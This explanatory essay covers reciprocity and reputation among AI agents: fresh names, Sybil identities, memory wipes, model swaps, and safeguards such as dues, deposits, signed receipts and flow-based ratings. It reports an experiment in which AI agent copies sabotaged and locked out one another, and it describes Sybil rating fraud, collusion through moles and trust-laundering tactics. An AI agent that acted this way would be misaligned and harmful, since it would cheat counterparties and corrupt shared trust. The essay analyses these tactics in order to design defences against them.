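An agent whose score has fallen below everyone's cut-off may never get a chance to raise it. But it may be able to register again under a new name, with no record at all. Theories of reciprocity usually rule this out, because they assume that an agent and its record stay together. AI agents can break that link in four ways:

| What changes | Example | Assumption that fails |
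|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a new name | B refuses to help A, then registers again as E | A refusal stays with the agent that made it |
| One party uses many names at once | B's owner runs ten agents and presents them as independent | Each name belongs to a different party |
| The name stays but the memory goes | B owes A a slot, and B's owner deletes B's notes | Agents know what they owe and what others owe them |
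| The name stays but the model changes | B's owner replaces the language model that makes B's decisions | Whatever earned the record still makes the decisions |

New names let an agent escape a bad record or invent a good one. Wiping an agent's memory or replacing its model leaves its public record unchanged, but that record may no longer describe how the agent will behave.

### Why do free names make newcomers suspect?

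A new name helps an agent whenever others treat strangers better than known refusers. Under Sen's balance rule, B needed about 78 requests on average to get four slots from A without returning any. If B took a new name after each slot, A would treat every request as a first request and agree half the time, so B would need about eight. A new name also raises a score of −3 to zero under image scoring, and a score of 0.44 to 0.5 in the rating system Cairn.

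*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how resetting records affects cooperation. In its model, a large group of agents meets in random pairs each round, and everyone can see the full history of every name. For example, each agent in a pair might have a slot that the other could use. If both help, they get 2 each, but an agent that refuses while its partner helps gets 3.

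If names are permanent, the group can punish a refusal in the next round, when the offender has to give a slot and gets none. The offender earns 3 and then −1, an average of 1 per round, so it does better to cooperate and earn 2 per round. If agents can change names at will and the others trust newcomers, the offender can avoid the punishment by taking a new name. It then earns 3 per round by refusing and resetting each time.

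The others cannot tell this agent from a newcomer, so to punish it they have to treat every new name like an offender. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". A newcomer helps an established agent, which refuses to help in return. A cheat that helps first in this way, refuses once and then resets earns −1 and then 3, so its average is 1 again. But an honest newcomer also earns −1 in its first round, instead of the 2 it would have earned if the others had trusted it. It loses 3 because other agents might have lied about being new.

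Suppose that a tenth of the agents leave after each round and newcomers replace them. The newcomers then lose a total of 0.3 per agent per round. Established agents gain part of this, since each saves 1 by refusing a newcomer. The group therefore loses 2 per entrant, or 0.2 per agent per round, which is a tenth of what it could earn with permanent names. The actual loss is slightly lower because newcomers that meet help each other.

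### Could the group charge less?

The dues in this example are higher than they need to be. Friedman and Resnick let established agents demand dues only some of the time, using a random signal that everyone can see. Suppose they demand dues with probability q. An established agent that refuses to help gains 1 now and, with probability 0.9, is still there in the next round to return as a newcomer. A newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting an established agent and losing 3 if dues are in force. By giving up its old name, the agent also gives up a 10% chance of meeting a newcomer and saving 1. Refusing does not pay if

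0.9 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) × q ≥ 1

so q must be at least 0.40. At that level, the group loses only about 0.07 per agent per round.

When agents can reset their records, a group cannot do much better than to have established agents refuse favours to newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved this for large groups in which agents stay for several rounds and occasionally make mistakes. In any equilibrium, established agents must expect to gain enough more than newcomers that nobody benefits from cheating and starting again. Refusing newcomers creates this gap with the least loss to the group, because the established agent gains part of what the newcomer loses. If newcomers instead had to begin by exchanging small favours, nobody would gain what they lost.

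Agents could deter cheating without dues if they all permanently stopped helping after any agent refused to help. But a single mistake or a single malicious agent would then end all cooperation. Stopping for only a few rounds doesn't solve the problem, since some agent in a large group makes a mistake in almost every round. The group could instead waive the dues after any round without a refusal, but a large group would hardly ever have such a round.

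Dues are hardest on agents that don't stay long. An agent that stays for ten rounds loses 1 in the first round as its full dues and earns 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 17. An agent created for a single job would lose 1 by joining, so it would stay away even if it was honest.

Human traders have long given newcomers worse terms. Friedman and Resnick report that sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, but send goods to established buyers immediately. People who traded cards for the game Magic online expected the partner without a reputation to send a card first. Designers can also build distrust of newcomers into the scoring. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes Sporas, where newcomers start with the lowest possible reputation, so no agent can improve its score by changing its name.

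### What if agents can erase single entries?

An agent that takes a new name loses the good parts of its record along with the bad. If it could delete only its refusals, it would keep its established name and would not have to prove itself again as a newcomer. Businesses sometimes try to do this on review sites by paying dissatisfied customers to remove their comments.

Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied large populations in which agents decide after each meeting whether to keep or erase the new entry in their records, but cannot forge entries. A partner sees only the entries an agent has kept, not the dates of those entries or how many meetings the agent has had. Pei proved that agents with long enough lives almost never cooperate under these conditions.

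An agent's prospects can never get worse, because it can always refuse, erase the refusal and keep the record it already had. It therefore helps only if helping improves its prospects. Suppose an agent's discount factor is 0.9. Even if it got a slot in every future round and never gave one, its future would be worth at most 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Each favour it gives lowers its payoff by 1 now, so the favour must add at least 1/0.9, or 1.11, to the value of that future. The agent can therefore have a reason to help at most 27 times, even if it stays for 10,000 rounds.

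Longer lives have the opposite effect in Friedman and Resnick's model. Fewer agents are new in any round, so less payoff is lost in sustaining cooperation. The results differ because agents in this model must either keep their whole record or abandon it.

Pei found that some cooperation can survive if agents live neither too long nor too briefly, but only in games where an agent gains more by refusing a partner that helps than by refusing one that refuses. In one equilibrium with cooperation, agents that have helped at least once are "seniors" and help nobody. The rest are "juniors", who always help seniors and sometimes help each other, because one recorded favour makes them seniors too. If agents live too long, there are so many seniors that becoming one brings little benefit.

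This does not work for computing slots, because giving one up lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does. Pei showed that games like this one have no cooperative equilibrium once agents have small private differences in their payoffs. The condition for cooperation is roughly reversed when agents cannot erase entries, as in Heller and Mohlin's model.

Erasure also makes it harder for honest agents to show that they are honest. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) considers a firm that serves one customer after another. An honest firm always supplies good quality and never erases anything, while an opportunistic firm easily erases its failures. Both kinds have spotless records, so customers can judge a firm only by the length of its record. If firms usually last a long time, customers expect an honest firm to have a long record, so they distrust any firm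 with a short one.

The opportunist still has an incentive to build a reputation, but building one takes so long that the opportunist gains almost nothing overall. Pei concludes that even a small share of opportunists can eliminate the returns from building a reputation. Honest firms cannot solve this by agreeing to show only part of their histories, unless customers already believe that most firms are honest.

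### Trusting strangers as much as recent strangers deserved

Friedman and Resnick's dues don't depend on how many newcomers are cheats. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) proposed adjusting trust in strangers to experience. An agent counts the favours strangers have recently given and received, and it helps the next stranger with a probability equal to the number given divided by the number received.

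To make old experience fade, the agent scales the two numbers after each update so that they always add up to a constant, which was 10 in the simulations. Suppose A starts with five favours given by strangers and five received, so it is certain to help the next one. If strangers keep taking slots and giving none, the probability changes as follows:

| Favours strangers have taken since then | Chance that A helps the next stranger |
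|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 24% |

If a stranger then gives somebody a slot and A learns of it, the probability rises from 24% to 36%. A only has to know which strangers gave or received something, not which ones refused to help.

Feldman and colleagues tested this rule in a simulated file-sharing network, where each favour gave the receiver 7 points and took 1 from the giver. At first, a third of the agents helped everyone, a third helped those with a good balance of giving and receiving, and a third always refused. The refusers took a new name after every exchange. Agents tended to switch to whichever strategy seemed to do best.

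Cooperation failed completely when the agents that looked at balances always helped strangers. Always refusing strangers worked if everyone shared their records, but failed if each agent had only its own, because two agents that had never met would refuse each other and never start cooperating. With private records, the adaptive rule worked much better than always refusing strangers. With shared records, it did equally well until about 10% of the population was leaving each round, the same turnover as in the computing-slot example.

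Newcomers fared better in the simulation than Friedman and Resnick's proof seems to allow, but the simulation met a weaker condition. Friedman and Resnick require that no agent could gain by cheating, even in a way nobody has tried yet. Under Feldman and colleagues' default settings, agents only copied strategies that others were already using, so cheating could not return once it had died out, whereas a language model might think of cheating on its own.

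Adaptive trust also makes each newcomer's treatment depend on how unrelated agents behaved before it arrived. If ten cheats have just taken slots from A, an honest newcomer has only a 24% chance of getting a slot.

### How do Sybil identities avoid dues?

Dues discourage cheating only if the newcomer gives something up. Suppose B's owner registers ten agents, and each of them reports that another gave it a slot. The agents don't have to give any slots, and any they do give stay with the same owner. All ten now look like established helpers. B's owner can then refuse with a different agent each round and earn 3 every time, as if the others trusted newcomers.

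This trick would rarely work in Friedman and Resnick's model, because agents meet at random and two names with the same owner are unlikely to meet in a large group. In a market where agents choose their partners, the owner can have those two names meet as often as it likes.

Feldman and colleagues simulated false praise of this kind. Whenever two selfish agents met, each claimed the other had done it 100 favours. Honest agents that added up all the reports believed these claims, and cooperation failed at every population size tested. Cooperation recovered when agents counted only help they could trace back to themselves through a chain of other agents.

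Colluders can get around such tracing with a "mole", which does real favours for outsiders and then vouches for the other colluders. Feldman and colleagues expect a mole to give up eventually, since it does the favours while the others benefit. That argument doesn't hold for Sybil identities, where one owner controls both the mole and the agents it vouches for. The owner will keep the mole working as long as the group benefits overall.

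As Prost recounts, the computer scientist John Douceur showed that preventing Sybil attacks requires a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

### What do registries of AI agents show?

ERC-8004 lets anyone register an AI agent on Ethereum and similar blockchains, and lets others publish ratings of it. Owners may not rate their own agents, but they can get around this rule by using a new wallet. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed a service.

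To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues used the fact that a new wallet needs money to pay transaction fees. They traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. If several reviewers led back to the same source, they flagged them all and recalculated every agent's score without those reviewers' ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
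|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the remaining agents' scores | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Median cost of publishing one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The effect on scores covers only agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings: 164 on Ethereum, 154 on BNB Smart Chain and 2,677 on Base. Most ratings used a scale from 0 to 100. Flagged ratings typically raised an agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

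Lower scores don't necessarily mean someone attacked these agents. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder published 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total, and most of these were exactly 70. An automated system that gives nearly everyone 70 will lower the score of any agent that others rate above 70.

Shared funding does not prove shared control, because a company might fund wallets for unrelated customers. But some of the reviewers' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 then made no further transactions.

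A dollar buys about 370 ratings at the median price on Base. An agent rarely needs that many, since one more top rating would raise the median agent's average to 90 in each of the three registries. Agents on Base with identifiable payments had typically earned $0.70, about 259 times the price of a rating.

A reviewer also does not have to show that it dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. Newcomers could not meaningfully pay dues under these rules, because recording a favour typically costs less than six cents, whether or not it happened.

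Reviewers can also withdraw their ratings. The registry marks a withdrawn rating without deleting it, so the withdrawal remains visible, whereas Pei's agents could hide their erasures. But the registry's summary leaves withdrawn ratings out of the average, so an agent that reads only the summary will not notice them.

Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether false ratings led anyone to choose a worse agent or lose money. The ratings are also for services, many of them paid, so they show how easily an owner can fake a reputation but not how agents use reputations to decide whether to do favours.

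### How many principals stand behind the names?

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and earn reputation points called karma. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz on a flaw in the site, counts 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026 but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register more agents.

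Moltbook also could not confirm that an account belonged to an AI agent. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to check whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a post.

An owner may have honest reasons to run many agents, and the average does not show how many each owner had. But if others gave every new agent one slot on trust, an owner with 88 agents could collect slots worth 264 before giving any. Extending trust once per name therefore exposes others to much larger losses than extending it once per owner.

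Neither Moltbook's figures nor those from the ERC-8004 registries show how often AI agents abandon a bad record. The 79 wallets that became inactive belonged to reviewers, which had no bad records to abandon.

### What happens when an agent forgets?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) explains that an AI agent's memory is a separate module. An owner can therefore wipe it without changing anything else, including the agent's name.

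Suppose A and B use Sen's rule and A has given B one slot. B's balance with A is 3, so B is 98% likely to agree when A asks for a slot. If B's owner wipes its memory, the balance returns to zero and the probability drops to 50%. B still follows the same rule but no longer has a record of the debt.

A still has an accurate log, which may show that B has repaid every favour so far. But B repaid them because it could read its own notes, and without those notes the log is a poor guide to what B will do next. If B refuses a request from A, A will think that B has defaulted. If B asks A for another slot, A is only 21% likely to agree because A's balance is −1, and B has no way of understanding why.

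A could show B the log. If B learns that A will stop helping until it gets a slot back, B again has a reason to repay. However, an agent with no memory cannot tell a real debt from an invented one, so A could claim slots it never gave. A shared public log would protect B better, since B could look up its own record there. Memory loss therefore harms indirect reciprocity through public records less than it harms private favour accounts.

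If the creditor loses its memory instead, the debtor is freed from its obligation. Suppose that A and B help each other until one of them refuses, and that A's owner wipes A's memory with probability w after each round. If B refuses, it loses A's help only until the next wipe. B should therefore discount future help by δ(1 − w) instead of δ. For computing slots, this factor must be at least 0.5 for B to have a reason to help. With δ = 0.9, that holds if A loses its memory after fewer than 44% of rounds. If a slot is worth only 1.5 to the receiver, the limit falls to 11%.

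Anthropic points out that AI agents enter a market with "no colleague who remembers them", but its experiments do not test what happens when one of two trading partners forgets. Kumar and colleagues come closer by comparing coding agents with and without memory, but they do not show how an agent that remembers being owed a favour would treat one that has forgotten owing it.

### What if a different model takes over the name?

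Owners replace an agent's language model to save money or get better results. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) formally describe agents on blockchains, listing an agent's identifier and its model as separate parts. They note that the model "may be opaque" to others. B's partners may therefore see the same name and history before and after B's owner replaces its model.

How much a change of model matters depends on what a reputation is for. Friedman and Resnick treat reputations as a motive to behave well, not as a sign of an agent's underlying quality, and that motive can survive the change. If B is in good standing, its new model will lose the same future help by refusing a favour as the old one would have. It therefore has the same reason to cooperate, provided it understands this and gives weight to later gains.

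Models differ greatly in how readily they return favours. On Kumar and colleagues' shared machine, agents running on Claude Opus 5 showed reciprocity, while those running on Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. If B's owner switched from Opus 5 to Haiku 4.5, A would still see a long history of returned favours, but that history would be little evidence of whether B was still likely enough to return a favour to justify risking a slot.

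Anthropic found similar differences when models came into conflict. It gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. It did not mention the other copies. The copies began to sabotage one another. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled.

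A record can therefore become too harsh as well as too generous. If an agent earned a bad reputation while running on Opus 4.6 and its owner then switched it to Mythos 5, other agents might keep avoiding it even though it had become much easier to work with. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic compared separate runs and did not replace a model partway through a relationship.

A name can also pass to a different owner. In the ERC-8004 registries, each identity is a token that its holder can transfer, so a buyer can acquire an agent's history along with its name. On Moltbook, the flaw that Wiz found exposed the keys to every account, so anyone who obtained them could post as any agent, including those with a lot of karma.

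Trade in names can help cooperation. An agent about to leave a group normally has no more reason to help, but Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name keeps agents cooperating until they leave. However, the buyer's partners may then rely on a reputation that another agent earned.

Feldman and colleagues simulated the damage such a change can do. In their model, "traitors" build up a good reputation and then stop helping while keeping their names. They represent both agents that change strategy and stolen identities. When the other agents counted an agent's whole history, cooperation held until one agent turned traitor after about 600 rounds. The traitor did so well that others copied it, and cooperation collapsed.

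When agents considered only recent behaviour, they soon noticed traitors and cooperation stayed high. The same rule would help B's partners notice that a new model had stopped returning favours. It would also let an agent with a bad record clear it sooner, without changing its name.

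## Which safeguards work, and when is another mechanism better?

False claims, new names and Sybil identities are separate problems, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. A false claim by one party is the easiest to prevent. For example, A may say it gave B a slot while B denies it.

### Receipts signed by both parties

If the log accepts a favour only when both agents have signed for it with their cryptographic keys, A can't invent a favour alone and B can't deny one it has signed for. In the earlier condition for helping, q(1 − f)b > c, f was the chance that others believe a refuser's false claim. Signed receipts bring f close to zero unless the refuser has an accomplice.

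Signatures take almost no computation, but one agent has to act before the other. If A gives up the slot before B signs, B can keep the slot and withhold its signature. If B signs first, A can keep both the slot and the receipt. B has a reason to withhold its signature in a favour account, where the receipt adds to its debt, but not under image scoring. The two agents can limit the risk by splitting a large favour into small ones, each with its own receipt.

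An agent gains nothing by signing a record of its own refusal, so receipts cover only the favours agents give. That is enough to count favours, but not to apply a standing rule, which also depends on who refused whom. The operator of the shared machine could record refusals by logging every request.

Receipts also don't prevent collusion. Two agents can both sign for a slot that never changed hands, and they will readily do so if they have the same owner.

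### Tying agents to an accountable principal

A system can make this kind of collusion pointless by keeping records for owners instead of agents. Favours between agents with the same owner then don't count, a refusal by one agent counts against all of its owner's agents, and using extra names earns the owner no extra trust.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent identity with four parts: a cryptographic key for signing, a fingerprint of the agent's model and settings, a record of its behaviour, and a certificate from its owner. The certificate names the person responsible and limits what the agent may do. In one example, it allows a trading agent to make trades of up to $50,000 until the end of 2025. A similar certificate could state how many computing slots an agent may promise, so that others would know which promises its principal had authorised.

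The model fingerprint is meant to reveal when an owner replaces the model behind a name. But Ramil and colleagues do not rely on secure hardware to prove which model is running, so others may have to detect a replacement from the agent's behaviour. The system flags an agent that takes 220 milliseconds to respond if its owner says it responds within 200. A new model that is just as fast but returns fewer favours would pass this check.

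Owners can also use several identities. The framework accepts existing identifiers for people, including email addresses, which anyone can create in large numbers. Requiring verified legal identities would make this harder, but someone would have to verify them, and owners would lose their anonymity.

### How large must a deposit be?

Where owners remain anonymous, a system can charge for new names. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives an entry fee as a remedy for agents that cheat and return under a new name. In the earlier group where agents meet in pairs and a tenth leave after each round, an agent gains 1 by refusing a partner that helps. It then has a 90% chance of still being there to pay for a new name. With an entry fee F, cheating does not pay if

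0.9 × F ≥ 1

so F must be at least 1.11. An honest agent pays this once and earns 2 per round. That is about what a newcomer loses on average under the lightest newcomer dues that deter cheating.

A deposit is easier on honest agents because they get it back when they leave. It must be worth more than an agent can gain by cheating and leaving. If the group detects cheating with probability p, and the agent can gain G in this way, the deposit D must satisfy

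pD > G

Suppose B can take a slot from each of ten agents before any of them learns that B never returns favours. B gains 30 in total. If B has an 80% chance of being detected and losing its deposit, the deposit must exceed 30/0.8 = 37.5 to deter it. A smaller deposit is enough if B would also lose valuable future benefits from the group.

Honest agents can't use their deposits while the system holds them, and some may not have enough money to join. Somebody also has to decide who cheated, and a false accusation does more harm when it can take away an agent's deposit as well as damage its reputation.

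Deposits also work poorly for very small favours. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that both parties must agree to a deposit system before they deal with each other. Outside evaluators could decide disputes, but they may charge fees or set minimums of around $1, whereas a typical payment between AI agents and service providers is one cent.

### Why do symmetric ratings fail?

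Another approach is to make Sybil identities useless instead of expensive. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rating can do this. A rating is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of reports among agents, not on their names. One example is PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them.

Suppose A has the highest rating in a network and B has a low one. B's owner registers a copy of every agent, including A, and has the copies report about one another exactly what the originals report. The two halves of the network now look the same. A symmetric rating must score A's copy the same as A, so B's owner controls an agent that ties for first place. Loiseau notes that the result holds even if an attacker can add only one identity.

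A rating can avoid this problem by starting from the agent that is doing the rating. Suppose C wants to rate B. C has received four slots from A and two from D. B has given one slot to A and three to D. C's trust can be pictured as water flowing through pipes, each as wide as the number of slots given:

| Pipe | Width |
|---|---|
| C to A | 4 |
| C to D | 2 |
| A to B | 1 |
| D to B | 3 |

One unit can reach B through A, because the pipe from A to B has a width of 1. Two units can reach B through D, because C's trust in D limits the pipe between them to a width of 2. B's rating is the maximum flow, 1 + 2 = 3. This maximum always equals the smallest total width of pipes that must be blocked to separate C from B. Here, those are the pipes from A to B and from C to D.

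Suppose B's owner registers ten more agents, and each claims to have given B 100 slots. The pipes from B to these agents are 100 wide, but only three units of trust reach B, so none of the ten can have a rating above three. B's rating doesn't change. B can raise it by giving real slots to A or C.

Loiseau adds that maximum flow protects an agent's score but not its rank. Suppose another agent, E, has given two slots to A and three to B. Two units reach E through A and three through B, so E's rating is 5. B's owner can split B into two unconnected identities, one with the record of the slots B gave and the other with the record of the slots B got from E. The flow through B to E stops, and E's rating falls to 2. B's first identity still has a rating of 3, so it now ranks above E. PathRank, a different rule, also prevents this attack.

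### How much does it cost to fake a good rating?

Ramji and colleagues tested flow-based ratings on real payments through x402, a system that AI agents use to pay for online services. Their data cover 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. These payments were worth $6.1 million in total and were made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026.

The Anduin system helps a buyer choose a provider it has never used. It passes trust from the buyer to a provider it already pays, then to another buyer that pays the same provider, and finally to a new provider that the other buyer also pays.

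A fake buyer can pass on trust only if it pays a provider that the real buyer already uses, and the attacker does not get this money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that a fake provider's rating can't exceed the total the attacker spends on these payments, however many identities the attacker creates.

Plain maximum flow often gives several providers the same rating, because no rating can exceed what the buyer has spent. The version that worked best, amplified flow, widens the first pipe when several other buyers support the same new provider. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a provider it knows. A second buyer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and a third has paid $1 to each. Under plain flow, the new provider's rating is 4. Amplified flow doubles the width of the first pipe because two buyers support the new provider, so the rating rises to 8.

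Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings by using 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next. They then added a fake provider and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to get it to the top of all 813 buyers' lists, which averaged 381 candidates.

| Rating based on | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
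| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers that share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicted almost as well as counting buyers with a shared provider, and faking first place cost 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days. Deceiving only the largest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3% of its spending, so a fraud that brought in more than that would still be profitable.

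These figures assume that the attacker owns none of the providers that the buyers already use. If it owns one, its fake buyers can pay that provider, and the attacker gets the money back, minus transaction fees. The attacker could therefore run one good service to win trust for a bad one. Anduin also has no rating for a provider until another buyer with a shared provider has paid it, and it can't help a buyer that has never paid anyone.

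The test measured which providers buyers chose, not whether those providers did good work. If the same method were used for computing slots, B could get a good rating from C only after giving real slots to agents that C already relies on.

### Why are favour accounts harder to protect?

An agent uses up its credit in a favour account when it receives help, whereas a website keeps its rating when somebody visits it. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, point out that Sybil identities are more powerful when credit is used up in this way. If B's ten extra agents each have a rating of 3, each could claim three slots from C. Together they would get 30 slots, although B's own favours justified a rating of only 3.

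Seuken and Parkes proved that this problem affects every favour account that meets four conditions:

- Agents with no recorded favours do not affect anyone else's score.
- The account treats all names alike.
- A single report from an agent that has dealt with the evaluator can sometimes raise a stranger's score above the default.
- No agent can gain by misreporting favours.

The proof compares a real stranger with an invented one. If a stranger helps B, B's report raises the stranger's score with C. B can make the same report about a stranger it has invented, and C cannot tell the two apart. The invented stranger then claims a slot from C. Once it has used up its score, B invents another, so B can gain without limit and never has to do any work.

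Drop-Edge meets all four conditions, so it is open to this attack even though it removes the reward for misreports. Signed receipts wouldn't help, because B's owner can sign for both parties. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) later proposed requirements under which a reputation system can resist such attacks.

One solution is to use up trust whenever an agent relies on it. If one of B's agents takes a slot from C and doesn't return the favour, each link that carried C's trust to that agent loses one unit of capacity. All of B's agents depend on the same links, so together they can take only three slots without returning the favour.

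### Limiting what a cheat can take

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply this idea to payments between AI agents. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a buyer can make a payment only if there is enough trust on the routes between it and the seller. The system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback:

| Buyer's feedback | Reserved trust | Direct trust in the seller |
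|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Rises by the amount paid |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | Does not change |
| Negative | Disappears permanently | Does not rise |

Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to a dishonest owner's agents. Even if these agents create unlimited Sybil identities and claim to trust one another for 1,000 units each, honest agents have at most 20 units at risk at any moment, because every payment to the group must use one of the two links into it. Zhang and colleagues simulated up to 10,000 Sybil identities, and the amount at risk stayed the same. Under two simpler rules, which added up positive reviews or reported payments, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

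A new seller can buy its first trust with a nonrefundable fee. The fee equals the amount of trust the seller receives, so a seller that immediately cheats for that amount only breaks even.

A malicious buyer could instead use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. It must first pay honest sellers, because only those payments give it trust it can use. If routes are limited to ten links, it can then destroy at most 9 units of trust for each unit it has paid. A lower limit reduces this damage but also blocks more honest payments.

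The system also blocks many honest payments when few agents have dealt with each other. In a network of 1,055 agents based on Ethereum transactions, it could complete only half of the requested payments with routes of up to ten links. Another 44% were impossible with routes of any length. In larger and denser artificial networks, it completed nearly all requested payments.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits the amount at risk at any one time, not total losses. A seller can build up trust through honest work and then cheat. If buyers notice the fraud only after the feedback deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. Processing a payment over a single link also costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is more than the typical x402 payment.

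### Can agents turn favours into money?

In the one-token account, a token was worth something only to A and B. If other agents accept it too, A can earn a token by giving B a slot and spend it on a slot from C. Computer scientists call this kind of artificial money "scrip".

The economist Narayana Kocherlakota argued in "Money is Memory" (1998) that money serves as a simple record of past behaviour. If everyone could see everyone else's full history, a group could achieve anything it can achieve with money. An agent that holds a token has usually given something up for others, and an agent accepting the token doesn't need to know when or for whom.

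Scrip avoids several problems with reputations. C can refuse an agent that has no token, and nobody has to judge whether the refusal was justified. If A loses its memory, it keeps its tokens as long as it still has the key to its account. An agent gains no advantage by taking a new name if newcomers start with no tokens.

But somebody has to decide how many tokens to issue. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) illustrates the problem with a babysitting co-operative on Capitol Hill in Washington, whose members paid each other in coupons. At first there were too few coupons, so couples saved them and stayed at home, and others had little chance to earn any. The co-operative then issued more, and members began going out again. Eventually there were so many coupons that few couples wanted to babysit.

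In the model that Kash and colleagues use, an agent pays one token for each service. Agents offer to work only while they have fewer than a certain number of tokens. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent needs a slot every fifth round, has a discount factor of 0.95 and doesn't expect to earn more tokens soon. As in the two-agent account, each additional token is worth less to it than the last:

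| Tokens the agent already has | Value of one more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

Giving up a slot lowers this agent's payoff by 1, so it stops helping once it has four tokens. If every agent had four, nobody would give up a slot and the tokens would be worthless. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash. Up to that point, issuing more tokens helps because fewer agents run out. The best supply is therefore just below the level that causes a crash, so a designer who aims for it could cause one by issuing slightly too many tokens.

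The right supply of tokens also depends on how the agents behave. Altruists, who help without payment, have the same effect as extra tokens and bring a crash closer. AI agents that help out of habit would count as altruists, so a group with many of them would need fewer tokens. Hoarders collect tokens they will never use, which leaves fewer for everyone else but can prevent a crash when there are too many tokens.

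If each new name comes with free tokens, an owner can collect more of them by creating Sybil identities. Even without free tokens, an owner with several names is more likely to be chosen for work and so earns more. The first few extra names help most, so a moderate charge for each name can keep their number small. Agents without extra names may also benefit, because they get more chances to earn, but Sybil identities can cause a crash.

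Collusion, by contrast, usually helps everyone in this model. If a group of agents pools its tokens, a member that has run out can still get help. Kash and colleagues suggest that loans could bring the same benefit to agents outside such groups. But a lender must judge whether a borrower will repay, so it again needs a record of the borrower's behaviour and some protection against borrowers who default and return under a new name.

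### How do reputations compare with contracts?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested four ways to encourage cooperation among the same AI models:

- **Repetition:** Agents kept the same partners and saw what had happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Agents changed partners every round. In one version they saw a partner's recent actions, and in another they also saw how its earlier partners had behaved, and those agents' partners in turn.
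- **Mediation:** Agents proposed and voted on a mediator with a published plan. Each could then let the mediator decide for it.
- **Contracts:** Agents proposed and voted on payments that depended on what each of them did. Each then decided whether to accept the winning contract.

Tewolde and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the Trust Game and a three-player Public Goods Game. In the repetition and reputation tests, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested with and without reasoning. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

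The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 is what agents get if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they get if everyone does. The second column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average earnings | After selection | Highest-earning model | Lowest-earning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | GPT-5.2 (0.14) | GPT-4o (−0.13) |
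| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | Gemini without reasoning (0.65) | GPT-4o (0.50) |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 0.32 | Not tested | Qwen (0.40) | Gemini without reasoning (0.20) |
| Reputation, longer chain | 0.23 | Not tested | Qwen (0.32) | Gemini without reasoning (0.09) |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | Gemini with reasoning (0.87) | GPT-4o (0.24) |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | Gemini without reasoning (1.14) | GPT-4o (0.45) |

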